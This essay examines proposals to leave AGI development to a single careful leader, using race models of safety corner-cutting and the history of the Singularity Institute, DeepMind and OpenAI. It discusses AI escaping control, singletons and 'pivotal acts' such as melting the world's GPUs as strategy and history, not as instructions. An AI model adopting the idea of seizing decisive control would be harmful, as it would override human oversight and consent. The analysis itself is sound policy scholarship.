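# Proposals to concentrate AI development in one careful leader, and the rival labs that followed

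## The argument for one careful developer and how making it could backfire

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Several large companies are trying to build AGI, and some people who study the subject fear that the systems that follow it could escape human control and do catastrophic harm. Since the early 2000s, some of them have argued that the world would be safer if one safety-minded developer led the field while everyone else stayed behind, joined it or stayed out. Supporters of this careful-leader proposal have at different times wanted the leader to be a small non-profit, a company or a country.

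Critics say that people who argued for leaving AI development to one careful leader helped create that leader's rivals. The usual example is OpenAI, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded in 2015, partly in reaction to DeepMind, the London lab then leading the field. Whether the criticism is fair depends mostly on what particular founders knew and wanted, but also on the argument for a single leader, which is a serious one.

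### What a lead buys

The argument runs in three steps: a lead buys time, time buys safety work, and rivals use up the lead.

Suppose a developer has finished a very capable system and needs six more months to design, install and test the controls on it. Some of that work may have to wait until the system is finished, because it depends on how the system behaves. A developer with a ten-month lead can do all of it and still be first, but one with a two-month lead must either skip most of it or let a rival go first who may skip all of it. A lead also matters if the safe version of a system runs more slowly than the unsafe one, because only a developer with a large enough lead can run the safe version and stay ahead.

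Extra time may not make AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled the economics of labs racing through the last stretch of development. With the model's illustrative numbers, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. If safety research teaches nobody anything, however, delay increases the risk in the model because the world spends longer exposed to dangerous systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of stronger ones. By September 2026, he thought that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend)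 could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a lead is most useful near the end of development, and a developer who gets ahead ten years early has to keep its lead until then.

A leading lab will find it hard to stay careful when a rival is close behind, because every month it spends on checking is a month in which the rival may pass it. The rival faces the same calculation. The resulting pressure to spend less on safety is usually called race dynamics. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing states would find it harder to cooperate on safety research, and that secrecy would make public debate about the risks harder. Present leads are short. In a November 2026 essay, reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart,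 and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

How much a few months matter depends on how fast AI advances in the final stretch. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from modest to vastly superhuman ability within days or months, typically because a system has become good enough at AI research to improve itself. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* explains why people who expected a hard takeoff had a particular reason to dread a race. People can correct their mistakes if progress is gradual, but they get only one attempt if a system can advance faster than its makers can respond, and any pressure to hurry would affect that attempt. In Gan's slower scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every domain. Even so, it covers the second half of the capability scale in about the last three months, and Gan assumes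 that three-quarters of the danger is in that half.

A developer that came out of a hard takeoff in front might have been able to establish what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton. This is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thought a good singleton could solve coordination problems that independent powers cannot, including dangerous arms races. But he also warned that with a singleton, "all the eggs are in one basket." When one state among many goes wrong, others can overtake it, its people can leave, and its neighbours offer an example of something better. A bad singleton lacks these checks because it has no neighbours.

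Someone can want a careful developer to lead the field for a while without wanting it to become a singleton that rules the world. But Bostrom also noted that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use that lead to stop everyone else from catching up. Rivals may therefore take "we should be well ahead" to mean "we should be in charge", which is not an unreasonable reading if they assume a hard takeoff.

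### A model of the race

The best-known formal version of the argument is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The outcome depends only on the winner's AI, which works with probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

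A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much the race depends on skill as opposed to corner-cutting. Dropping all precautions raises a team's score by only 1, which helps little when capabilities vary widely.

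Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team shave a sliver off its safety. Its chance of winning goes up by that sliver divided by μ, and winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e to it. Against this, the team has made its own AI more dangerous by the same sliver, which costs it something only if it wins, one time in n. Teams stop cutting where the gain equals the loss:

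s × e / μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

When μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle at a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. The risk rises to 67% with three teams and 80% with five. It rises because each team expects to win less often and so gives less weight to the danger in its own product, not because the teams are more reckless by temperament.

The version in which every team knows every other team's capability is closest to the careful-leader argument. The top team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At the level this formula gives, the runner-up no longer gains by dropping precautions to overtake. A larger lead therefore makes the winner safer, while greater enmity makes it less safe. Extra teams shrink the lead. If capabilities are assigned at random, the average gap between two teams is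 a third of the whole range. With five teams, the gap between the top two averages a sixth.

The table gives the risk of disaster that follows from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues at two settings.

| What teams know | Setting | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Own capability only | μ = 1, e = 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | μ = 1, e = 1 | 67% | 83% |
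| Nothing | μ = 4, e = 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability only | μ = 4, e = 0.5 | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | μ = 4, e = 0.5 | 12% | 27% |

In the fifth row, the effect of adding teams reverses. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five makes the race slightly safer, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. In the fourth row, the number of teams doesn't matter, because past a certain point skill counts for so much that no team gains by taking any risk.

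Enmity can affect risk as much as the number of competitors does. In the earlier case of μ = 1 with no information, halving enmity to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50% to zero for two teams and from 80% to 60% for five. Conversely, two developers who come to distrust each other can go from no risk to 50% without any new competitor. A proposal to promote one leader could therefore do harm by creating distrust, even if it never led to a new lab.

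The model also understates the risk from a sole developer. It treats that risk as zero because a team with no competitors gains nothing by cutting corners, but this assumes that any team that wants complete safety can achieve it. The model leaves out a lone developer who wants safety but misjudges how to achieve it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), advancing the technology is itself risky, and even a monopolist keeps going until the added danger outweighs the added profit. Two rivals always go at least that far. How much farther they go depends on how quickly each can see that the other has stopped and whether each believes the other would ever stop.

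Later work mostly supports the claim that more competitors mean more danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts the total toward speed and away from safety. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of the change matters more than the levels. In a variant where every lab adds its own fixed amount of danger, each lab may slow down as others join, but total risk still rose in every case from one lab to five.

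Publishing findings could also remove the race in Gan's model, without concentration. If every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Gan says real releases fall short of this because they come late, leave things out and reach foreign rivals. The original model also makes the unusually harsh assumption that the slightest edge wins. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), lets luck play a part. Teams then gain less by skimping on safety, and the race is generally less dangerous. But the draft also drops the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, which makes the race more dangerous because losers tend to be the ones who cut corners.

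### Proposing and adopting

These models compare worlds with few teams to worlds with many, but none of them includes someone proposing that one developer should lead. Such a proposal is an attempt to move from many teams to few, which can fail and can also have other effects.

Harm from adopting is damage from putting the remedy into effect. The chosen leader may turn out to be careless, have its work stolen, or use its position to take power. Bostrom's basket is a warning of this kind. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives another, concluding that a single project under the direct control of the US government could damage national security more than the status quo does if it lacks enough caution and security.

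Advocating that AI development be concentrated in one careful lab can do harm even if no one adopts the proposal. For example, a speech in favour of the idea could lead someone to found a second lab. A failed proposal is in one respect the worst case, since it may bring in rivals without producing the careful leader.

The essay *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* reviews a small research institute's plan to build a benevolent superintelligence itself, and lists among the plan's faults that it predictably inspired others to join the race. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this confuses trying to build such a machine with talking loudly in public about how important such machines would be. He doubted that the building effort sped anything up. He thought there was a decent case that the talk did, but added that it also helped create the field of alignment research.

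Byrnes's distinction should also separate warning that superintelligence is coming and may be deadly from proposing that one group should build it first. A founder who started a lab after hearing only the warning is evidence that warnings can backfire. Starting a lab counts as evidence against the careful-leader proposal only if the founder was also reacting to the idea of a single leader.

### How a proposal could bring in rivals, or keep them out

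A proposal for one careful developer could draw in rivals by showing how large the prize is. To explain why it matters who gets to superintelligence first, its supporters have to say that the winner may gain enormous power, and not everyone who hears this will decide to stay away. In Gan's model, one parameter sets how strongly arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize. With three labs, halving it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the chance to 81%. Persuading labs that the first to arrive takes everything would push them toward the higher risk, whether or not the claim is true.

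The choice of leader also matters, because someone may accept the whole case for a single careful developer and be horrified by the candidate. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* describes how this distrust escalates when each team, having more reason to trust itself than the other, sees the other hurrying and hurries too, to keep the result out of the wrong hands. Fudenberg and Koh reached a similar result in a formal model of two firms. When each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. Even a call for general restraint can meet this kind of suspicion. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei asked in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the request as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony".

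Advocates may also give away useful information. To recruit staff and raise money, they have to describe a route, a timetable or the state of their own work, and a listener can then copy the route or discover that the gap is smaller than it looked. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know more about one another's capabilities generally take greater risks, which makes such knowledge an information hazard.

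The careful-leader argument can also give rivals a moral reason to compete. It doesn't specify who should lead, so anyone who finds it convincing and thinks themselves more careful or public-spirited than the current front-runner can see competing as a duty. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a version of this complaint about Anthropic in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that by racing toward superintelligence while setting an example of good practice, the company induces others to race as well as to copy the practice. The reasoning also works for states. Anthropic argued in 2026 that democracies must lead authoritarian governments in AI, and any government that sees itself as the responsible one can claim that it must lead too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts this response as a drawback of racing, because one side's race makes the other side more likely to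 race.

A strong leader might instead keep rivals out. Fudenberg and Koh cite older economic research on patent races in which firms that fall far enough behind become discouraged. Emery and colleagues similarly found that competitors in their AI race compete less when they learn that they are far apart. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes firms that hold back from entering so that others can run the dangerous experiments first, with the result that too few enter. A leader's caution may also spread. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly gives its competitors a reason to slow down too, according to a summary published by UChicago Harris (2026). Gan was less hopeful, because restraint by one lab alone achieves much less in his calibration than a rule that binds everyone.

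The evidence on what laggards do is mixed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. An experimental game is very different from a company with investors, but the finding suggests that falling behind can make people reckless before it makes them quit. Wioletta Dziuda, who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, explained in the Harris summary why a firm might join even a race with a negative expected payoff. A catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

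A leader can discourage newcomers only if it is far ahead and they can see that it is, while a speech is enough to provoke them. A proposal made before anyone has much of a lead therefore risks provoking newcomers and has little chance of deterring them.

### Four questions for every case

All of these could happen. To claim that a proposal caused a particular lab to be founded, a critic has to answer four questions.

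1. Did the founders know of the proposal? General alarm about AI does not count.
2. Did they object to concentration itself? Some founders may have wanted money or scientific glory. Others may have disliked one company or one person and been quite content with a single leader of their own choosing.
3. Did the proposal change what they did? It might have affected whether they started a lab at all, but also the date, the budget, the legal form, or the decision to publish research.
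4. Would they, or others, have entered anyway? If so, the proposal explains less than it seems to.

The proposal may still have backfired even if the answer to the question about concentration is "no". A founder who wanted to be the careful leader in someone else's place has accepted the argument and acted on it. The hardest question is whether rivals would have appeared anyway, because nobody can observe a world in which the advocates kept quiet. The economic models give some reason to think rivals would have, since a large enough prize attracts firms on its own. Timing still matters, because a rival that enters three years earlier than it otherwise would have takes three years off the leader's lead.

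On each question, what people wrote at the time should outweigh what they said later. People remember their motives as neater once they know the outcome, and founders usually have a reputation, and often a fortune, that depends on the story they tell. The discussion under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* shows how quickly even well-informed people's accounts diverge. The post's author remarked that it now took hard-to-find evidence to establish what everyone on the forum had known 12 years before. One participant, who had spent several hours a week with the institute's researchers for about a decade, remembered a strategy of doing technical research, building up a field and improving the judgement of decision-makers. Another cited two documents from 2001 as evidence that the institute had planned from early on to build the machine.

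Recollections given in a lawsuit deserve even more caution. Each party wants to win, lawyers prepare the testimony, and the questions follow the legal issue, which may be who promised what to whom rather than why anyone founded a lab. An old email used as an exhibit, by contrast, records what its author wrote at the time, although the side that produced it chose which emails to show. Writing from the time can also mislead, especially when its author wanted something from the reader, so a private message between co-founders is a better guide to motive than a launch announcement meant to attract staff and money.

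## The Singularity Institute's plan to build Friendly AI and the founding of DeepMind

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence made one of the earliest proposals for a single careful leader in AI development, and it meant to be that leader. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to create a Friendly AI, its name for a superintelligence designed to act on human values. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By then Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind in London, with money from one of the institute's largest donors. Critics treat DeepMind as the first rival that the plan brought into the field.

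### A team that would build it first

In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) described the institute's original goal as reaching smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption over the next few years, and in about 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making such an AI safe. *Creating Friendly AI*, his 2001 design for a machine that would improve itself and stay benevolent, therefore dates from a time when the institute was still trying to reach that goal quickly.

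In 2011 the Singularity Institute still intended to build Friendly AI itself. Its *Research Areas* (2011) divided the work into theory, tools, and system design and implementation, and left most of the design and implementation to a second phase. In February 2011 the institute's staff described their plans to Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to Karnofsky's notes (2011), they were still laying the groundwork for a project to build Friendly AI, which might cost several million dollars a year once they had the right team. At the time they were spending about $500,000 a year in total. In a video posted the same year, Yudkowsky said his job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one, explaining, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

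The staff told Karnofsky that their ultimate mission was to get Friendly AI built before unfriendly AI. They were wary of patents and commercial products because any knowledge useful for building AGI might help the wrong people. They also argued that a small team would be safer. Carl Shulman, a researcher paid by the institute, wrote that a main purpose of a small team was to have people who could stop, and would abandon a design they couldn't show to be safe.

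Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, doubted that any team could meet that standard. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, a 2013 post on the online forum LessWrong, he pointed out that philosophers have fully solved almost none of their major problems, while a Friendly AI design might permanently lock in answers to several of them. He feared that Yudkowsky would get the answers wrong and believe he had them right. Yudkowsky replied that the real answers would probably fit on a page once the confusion had cleared, and that he didn't consider other philosophers' failures a good guide to his own chances.

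Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, was at least as pessimistic. He put the chance of disaster on switching on the AI above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the design. He also thought the institute's arguments would raise the risk of catastrophe if people accepted them, because the arguments encouraged developers to build AI that acts on its own goals instead of AI that only answers questions. His warning concerned the kind of AI people would build, not how many labs would build it.

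In the same 2013 thread, Dai argued that only a singleton could stop competition among AI developers from gradually displacing human values. He objected to a small group trying to settle deep philosophical questions in a hurry, not to concentration itself.

### How far this was the main plan

People who knew the institute well still disagree about how seriously it meant to build an AI. During the 2025 discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai used Perplexity, an AI search service, to compile a chronology of the institute's strategy. In 2000 its stated mission was to create a Friendly AI. By 2007 this had changed to "developing" safe AGI, and in 2010 to developing the theory of it. The 2013 bylaws listed research, raising awareness and giving advice, and added that MIRI would build a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary". Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive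 director, called this wording a compromise with Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser hoped MIRI would never have to build one, whereas Yudkowsky usually talked as if MIRI, or a group much like it, would. The institute also didn't always keep to a single team. In 2008 it helped provide seed money for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project.

In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed strategy with Karnofsky and two other sceptics, one of whom was Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript. In it, Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so the mission was to go and do it. He said the work didn't have to happen in MIRI's basement, but he had never had much hope of taking a set of results to an unrelated AGI project 30 years later.

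Dai's 2025 post originally described the plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that there was a huge difference between planning to take over the world and advising whoever builds very powerful AI to use it to stop others from building something hostile. Dai changed the phrase to "world-altering". Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, remembered conversations there about "pivotal acts", single interventions big enough to end the danger, such as melting all the world's graphics processors. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, she was told that this was much too small. She wasn't sure how far MIRI meant to carry out such an act itself. Dai guessed that people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was the keenest to be personally involved in building the AI.

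MIRI dropped the plan in stages. By 2013 it had stopped insisting on building the AI itself, though it still wanted some careful project to get there first. Sometime between 2014 and 2016 it stopped aiming for an AI that would look after humanity's long-term future and began aiming for a limited one that could perform a pivotal act. Its 2017 strategy still called for a careful, secretive project to build that system. In 2020 it reported that the research it had been most excited about had largely failed, and since 2023 its first priority has been an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

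In 2009 and 2010, DeepMind's founders could react only to what they believed about the Singularity Institute, not to what its staff privately intended, and one of the founders wrote down his beliefs about it.

### From the institute to DeepMind

According to an article that Dai cites, Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Yudkowsky wasn't yet worried about AI, so Legg can't have heard him argue for leaving it to one careful team. Legg went on to do mathematical research on what general intelligence is, which the institute's research page listed among the important work in the area. On Halloween 2009 he spoke about machine superintelligence to 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, singled out the scenario on his last slide, set in the early 2020s, as the climax of the talk.

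That year Legg also wrote a blog post about how to fund safe AGI, which a LessWrong user later shared as *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*. Legg wrote that, from the outside, the institute seemed to think AGI was so dangerous that only a centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system had any hope of being safe. He thought that "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" was almost certain to fail. He wanted a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. General safety work would continue in the background until one team began to succeed, and then everyone would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

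Legg's criticism is the closest evidence from the time of a DeepMind founder reacting against concentration. He knew of the plan and rejected it in writing before he co-founded the company. But he objected that a single team working under such tight constraints would never get anywhere, not that it would be too powerful if it did. His own scheme was also fairly centralised, since one parent body would choose the teams and safety work would end up focused on a single design. The company he went on to co-found was itself a bet on a single team.

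DeepMind's funding came through the institute's social circle. Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and investor, was funding the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. The New Atlantis reported that on a panel at the 2009 summit, Thiel and Yudkowsky both talked about wanting to save the world. According to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel and secured his backing for DeepMind at the conference. Dai's article credits Yudkowsky with the introduction. Dai looked for an explanation of why Yudkowsky made it but couldn't find one.

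Thiel was also funding the institute at about the same time. Its staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that it had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, $250,000 of it from Thiel. He also invested in Vicarious, another AGI start-up with ties to the summit. Whatever Thiel thought of the institute's plan, he wasn't relying on one careful team, and his spending looked much like the portfolio that Legg had recommended. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and another of the institute's donors, has said that he took no part in DeepMind's first round, although he is often described as a founding investor. He invested in later rounds and, by his account, ended up with about 1% of the company.

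Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave Yudkowsky much more credit than these facts alone would justify. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, had helped DeepMind get funded when few people took AGI seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman's account resembles a pattern the researcher Richard Ngo describes, in which advocates produce the opposite of what they want. Altman knew firsthand why he started OpenAI, but he had no part in DeepMind's funding, and he was needling a prominent critic of his company. He also credited Yudkowsky's influence in general, including his warnings, talks and introductions, rather than the plan to have one group build the first superintelligence.

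### Dai's charge and Byrnes's reply

Most of Dai's objections in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* are about what would have happened if the plan had worked. He argues that a small team would have relied on controversial philosophy, probably missed hidden safety problems, and gained the power to alter or destroy the world without the world's consent. His last objection is that the plan predictably inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race and made it very hard for people calling for a pause to attract attention and resources.

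Dai's evidence in DeepMind's case is Legg's encounter with Yudkowsky's ideas and the introduction to Thiel. But Dai describes the plan as it stood in about 2013, three years after DeepMind's founding, so his claim has to rest on earlier versions of the plan. The word "predictably" is also hard to support from what he wrote at the time. In the 2004 passage he quotes, he suggested that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and exploring ways to enhance human intelligence. In 2013 he mentioned the problem of shortening AI timelines, but only as an aside to his main fear of philosophical mistakes.

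Steven Byrnes classed both of Dai's links as talking loudly about the importance of superintelligence rather than building one. He would be surprised if Hassabis had started DeepMind partly because he expected the institute to succeed and wanted to beat it. Byrnes guessed that Hassabis saw the institute as a safety group with no chance of building powerful AI, and noted that DeepMind took a very different technical approach.

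Byrnes admitted that he wasn't around at the time and that about a quarter of his comment was devil's advocacy, but what outsiders said at the time mostly supports him. Karnofsky told the institute's staff in 2011 that he found little in their record impressive, and noted their lack of patents and commercially viable innovations. In a conversation with Tallinn published by GiveWell (2011), he said there was a good chance that new tools would make the institute's work moot before AGI arrived. A start-up founder had little reason to fear being beaten by an organisation that looked like this.

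Building and talking overlapped more in practice than Byrnes's argument suggests. When the staff listed their work for Karnofsky, they included "evangelism", which meant getting more people interested and laying the groundwork for a team to build Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was going to an AGI conference at Google that year, hoping to make connections for the same purpose. A group that wants to build something has to talk to people to find recruits and donors. But a group that only wanted to warn people would also have needed donors, and might well have held the same conference.

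If the institute's publicity did speed up AI development, it may still have been worthwhile for the safety research it encouraged. One commenter on Dai's 2013 post said he would tentatively welcome anything that brought forward serious safety work by roughly twice as much as it brought forward AI itself. Nobody has worked out whether the institute's publicity met that standard. Byrnes had mixed feelings about the publicity, but leaned toward telling people when their lives are at risk. He also pointed out that in 2004 Dai had himself advised more publicity about the dangers.

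In a separate comment, Byrnes wrote that, as he understood it, the plan's supporters had always called it a very bad plan but better than every alternative, so listing its faults did not answer them. He asked Dai for a better plan. Dai proposed producing many more geniuses through cloning or embryo selection, and trying to delay AI until they were old enough to work on the problem. Byrnes objected in his longer comment, which also dealt with DeepMind, that existing geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so adding more would probably bring the same outcome sooner. Dai did not reply to the argument about DeepMind.

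Another reader called the claim about a pause plausible and asked for examples, but nobody gave any. The closest examples in the discussion concern human enhancement. In about 2011 Justin Shovelain circulated a document arguing that enhancing human intelligence should come before AI, and most of the two dozen people who read it agreed or nearly agreed. The effort then faded. Dai suspected that this was partly because Yudkowsky was optimistic about building Friendly AI directly, but said he had no direct evidence. Another participant recalled more recent conversations in which he said that enhancement needed funding and people replied that MIRI was surely already working on it. An organisation with a big plan can crowd out other work in this way without opposing it, but neither example involves a campaign for a pause.

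In the last long exchange, one participant said that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone was going to do it anyway, it might be right to build a safe one first. Dai answered that he would have been more forgiving if MIRI had said the first part publicly while pursuing its plans. He still wouldn't have endorsed the whole statement, because people tend to think they are careful and others are reckless. The two agreed that Yudkowsky had been somewhat overconfident but didn't settle by how much.

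### What the founders knew and wanted

Legg certainly knew of the proposal. Hassabis went to the institute's conference and probably knew of it too, but there is no record from 2010 of what he thought about it. Neither seems to have been alarmed by the idea of one group leading AI development. Legg's objection to concentration was practical, and Hassabis came to favour a single laboratory if it was his own.

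There is little sign that the proposal changed DeepMind's early direction. In an interview reported by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled that the 2010 pitch to investors was to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else. Nothing in that plan suggests a rival to beat, though the pitch was meant to raise money and Hassabis was recalling it 16 years later. The institute's influence is much clearer in the funding. Hassabis remembers that the venture capitalists were confused, which fits Altman's remark about how few people took AGI seriously. An investor like Thiel would have been hard to replace, and without the summit DeepMind might have started later or smaller.

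Other AGI efforts were under way by then. Vicarious had raised money, and in February 2011 the institute's staff told Karnofsky that a friend of their community had joined Google's AGI team. The institute may have helped a well-funded competitor start a year or several years earlier, but it probably didn't create the competition. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders even consider DeepMind's early lead lucky, because they think companies that cared less about safety would otherwise have led the field.

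Apart from Legg's blog post, the evidence shows that an idea and a set of contacts spread, but not that anyone was reacting against concentrating AI development. If the institute had planned to build nothing but had held the same conferences and given the same talks, Legg could still have heard Yudkowsky in 2000, and Hassabis could still have met Thiel.

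## DeepMind's plan for a single laboratory

Demis Hassabis hoped to gather the best people at DeepMind and have them finish a safe superintelligence before anyone else built a dangerous one. The Singularity Institute had planned something similar, but Hassabis had far more money and staff. He doesn't seem to have argued for the idea in public, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from *The Infinity Machine*, a biography by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby published in March 2026.

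### What Hassabis imagined, and who heard about it

Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd but shared its assumption that a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis imagined taking a group of elite scientists to a secluded research centre to work on nothing else. One model was the secret site in New Mexico where the Manhattan Project developed the atomic bomb. Another was the space station in *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted boy who trains there to fight an alien species. According to Mallaby, the idea came up in conversation from time to time, so it was probably more of a hope than a concrete plan.

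"Singleton" has a looser meaning here than in Bostrom's paper, since a lab that built the first superintelligence could still share it or hand it to governments. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that Hassabis planned to be an "AGI dictator", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI years after its founding, so his claim is better evidence of what people there believed about Hassabis than of what Hassabis intended.

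Mallaby also gathered his evidence long after the events. He worked on the book for nearly four years, interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours and spoke to about a hundred other people, though not to Sam Altman. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, he recalled Hassabis telling him that DeepMind's first London office was perfect because the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction at the pedestrian crossing outside, and "we are the new Manhattan Project". This is much better evidence of how Hassabis described DeepMind to a biographer in the 2020s than of what he was telling people in 2010. Still, the book isn't simply Hassabis's version. Mallaby let him comment on the manuscript without promising to change anything, and Hassabis disliked the chapter about his attempts to leave Google.

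*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation that drew on more than 80 interviews, provides some evidence of what Hassabis said earlier. It reports that he had always told his employees DeepMind would remain independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. It also reports that the founders believed their understanding of the risks made them uniquely able to protect the world. These beliefs make up most of the careful-leader argument, but they don't include the claim that everyone else should stay out.

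The employees heard about independence, and some of the people around Hassabis heard about the secluded research centre, but the public heard about neither until much later. If the single-lab plan led to a rival lab, it must have done so through the few people who learned of it privately. The most important of these was Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla.

### Musk's investment and the sale to Google

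Hassabis met Musk in 2012 at a conference organised by Peter Thiel's investment fund, and then visited him at SpaceX's rocket factory. Over lunch there, Musk said that a colony on Mars could preserve humanity if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people to Mars, which Musk hadn't considered. Musk's biographer Isaacson (2023) writes in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* that Musk was silent for almost a minute, and soon afterwards put $5 million into DeepMind so that he could monitor the company.

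Mallaby describes Musk's motives differently. In his account at the Council on Foreign Relations, Musk broke the silence by saying he wanted to do AI too, and then tried to buy DeepMind. Mallaby was compressing more than a year of events into an anecdote, but the difference matters because an investor who wants to keep watch on a lab is less likely to start his own than one who wants to build AI himself. In both versions, Hassabis warned Musk about AI over lunch, but neither mentions him proposing that a single lab should build it.

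A few weeks later, according to Isaacson, Musk told his friend Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, about DeepMind. Mallaby suggests that Musk's boasting about his investment may have helped prompt Google to buy the company, an outcome Musk later complained about.

Hassabis had meanwhile found it hard to fund DeepMind as an independent company. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto, and two of his students auctioned their services to technology companies. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and Google won at $44 million. Metz and colleagues write that the auction showed Hassabis how much large companies would pay for researchers, and that he decided he had no choice but to sell DeepMind. Thiel's fund had also become reluctant to invest more. Hassabis remembered being fed up with trying to justify to investors what he thought was the biggest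 thing of all time. In a passage of the biography quoted in Hindustan Times' *Sir Demis Hassabis*, he recalls deciding to go to Google: "I'll get a shitload of computers and then I'll solve intelligence."

DeepMind's founders set two conditions for a sale. Nobody could use its technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders more money than Google did but refused the conditions. Mallaby writes that Hassabis had tested Zuckerberg over dinner by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing, and lost interest when Zuckerberg was as excited about those as about AI. Google accepted the conditions and paid about $650 million.

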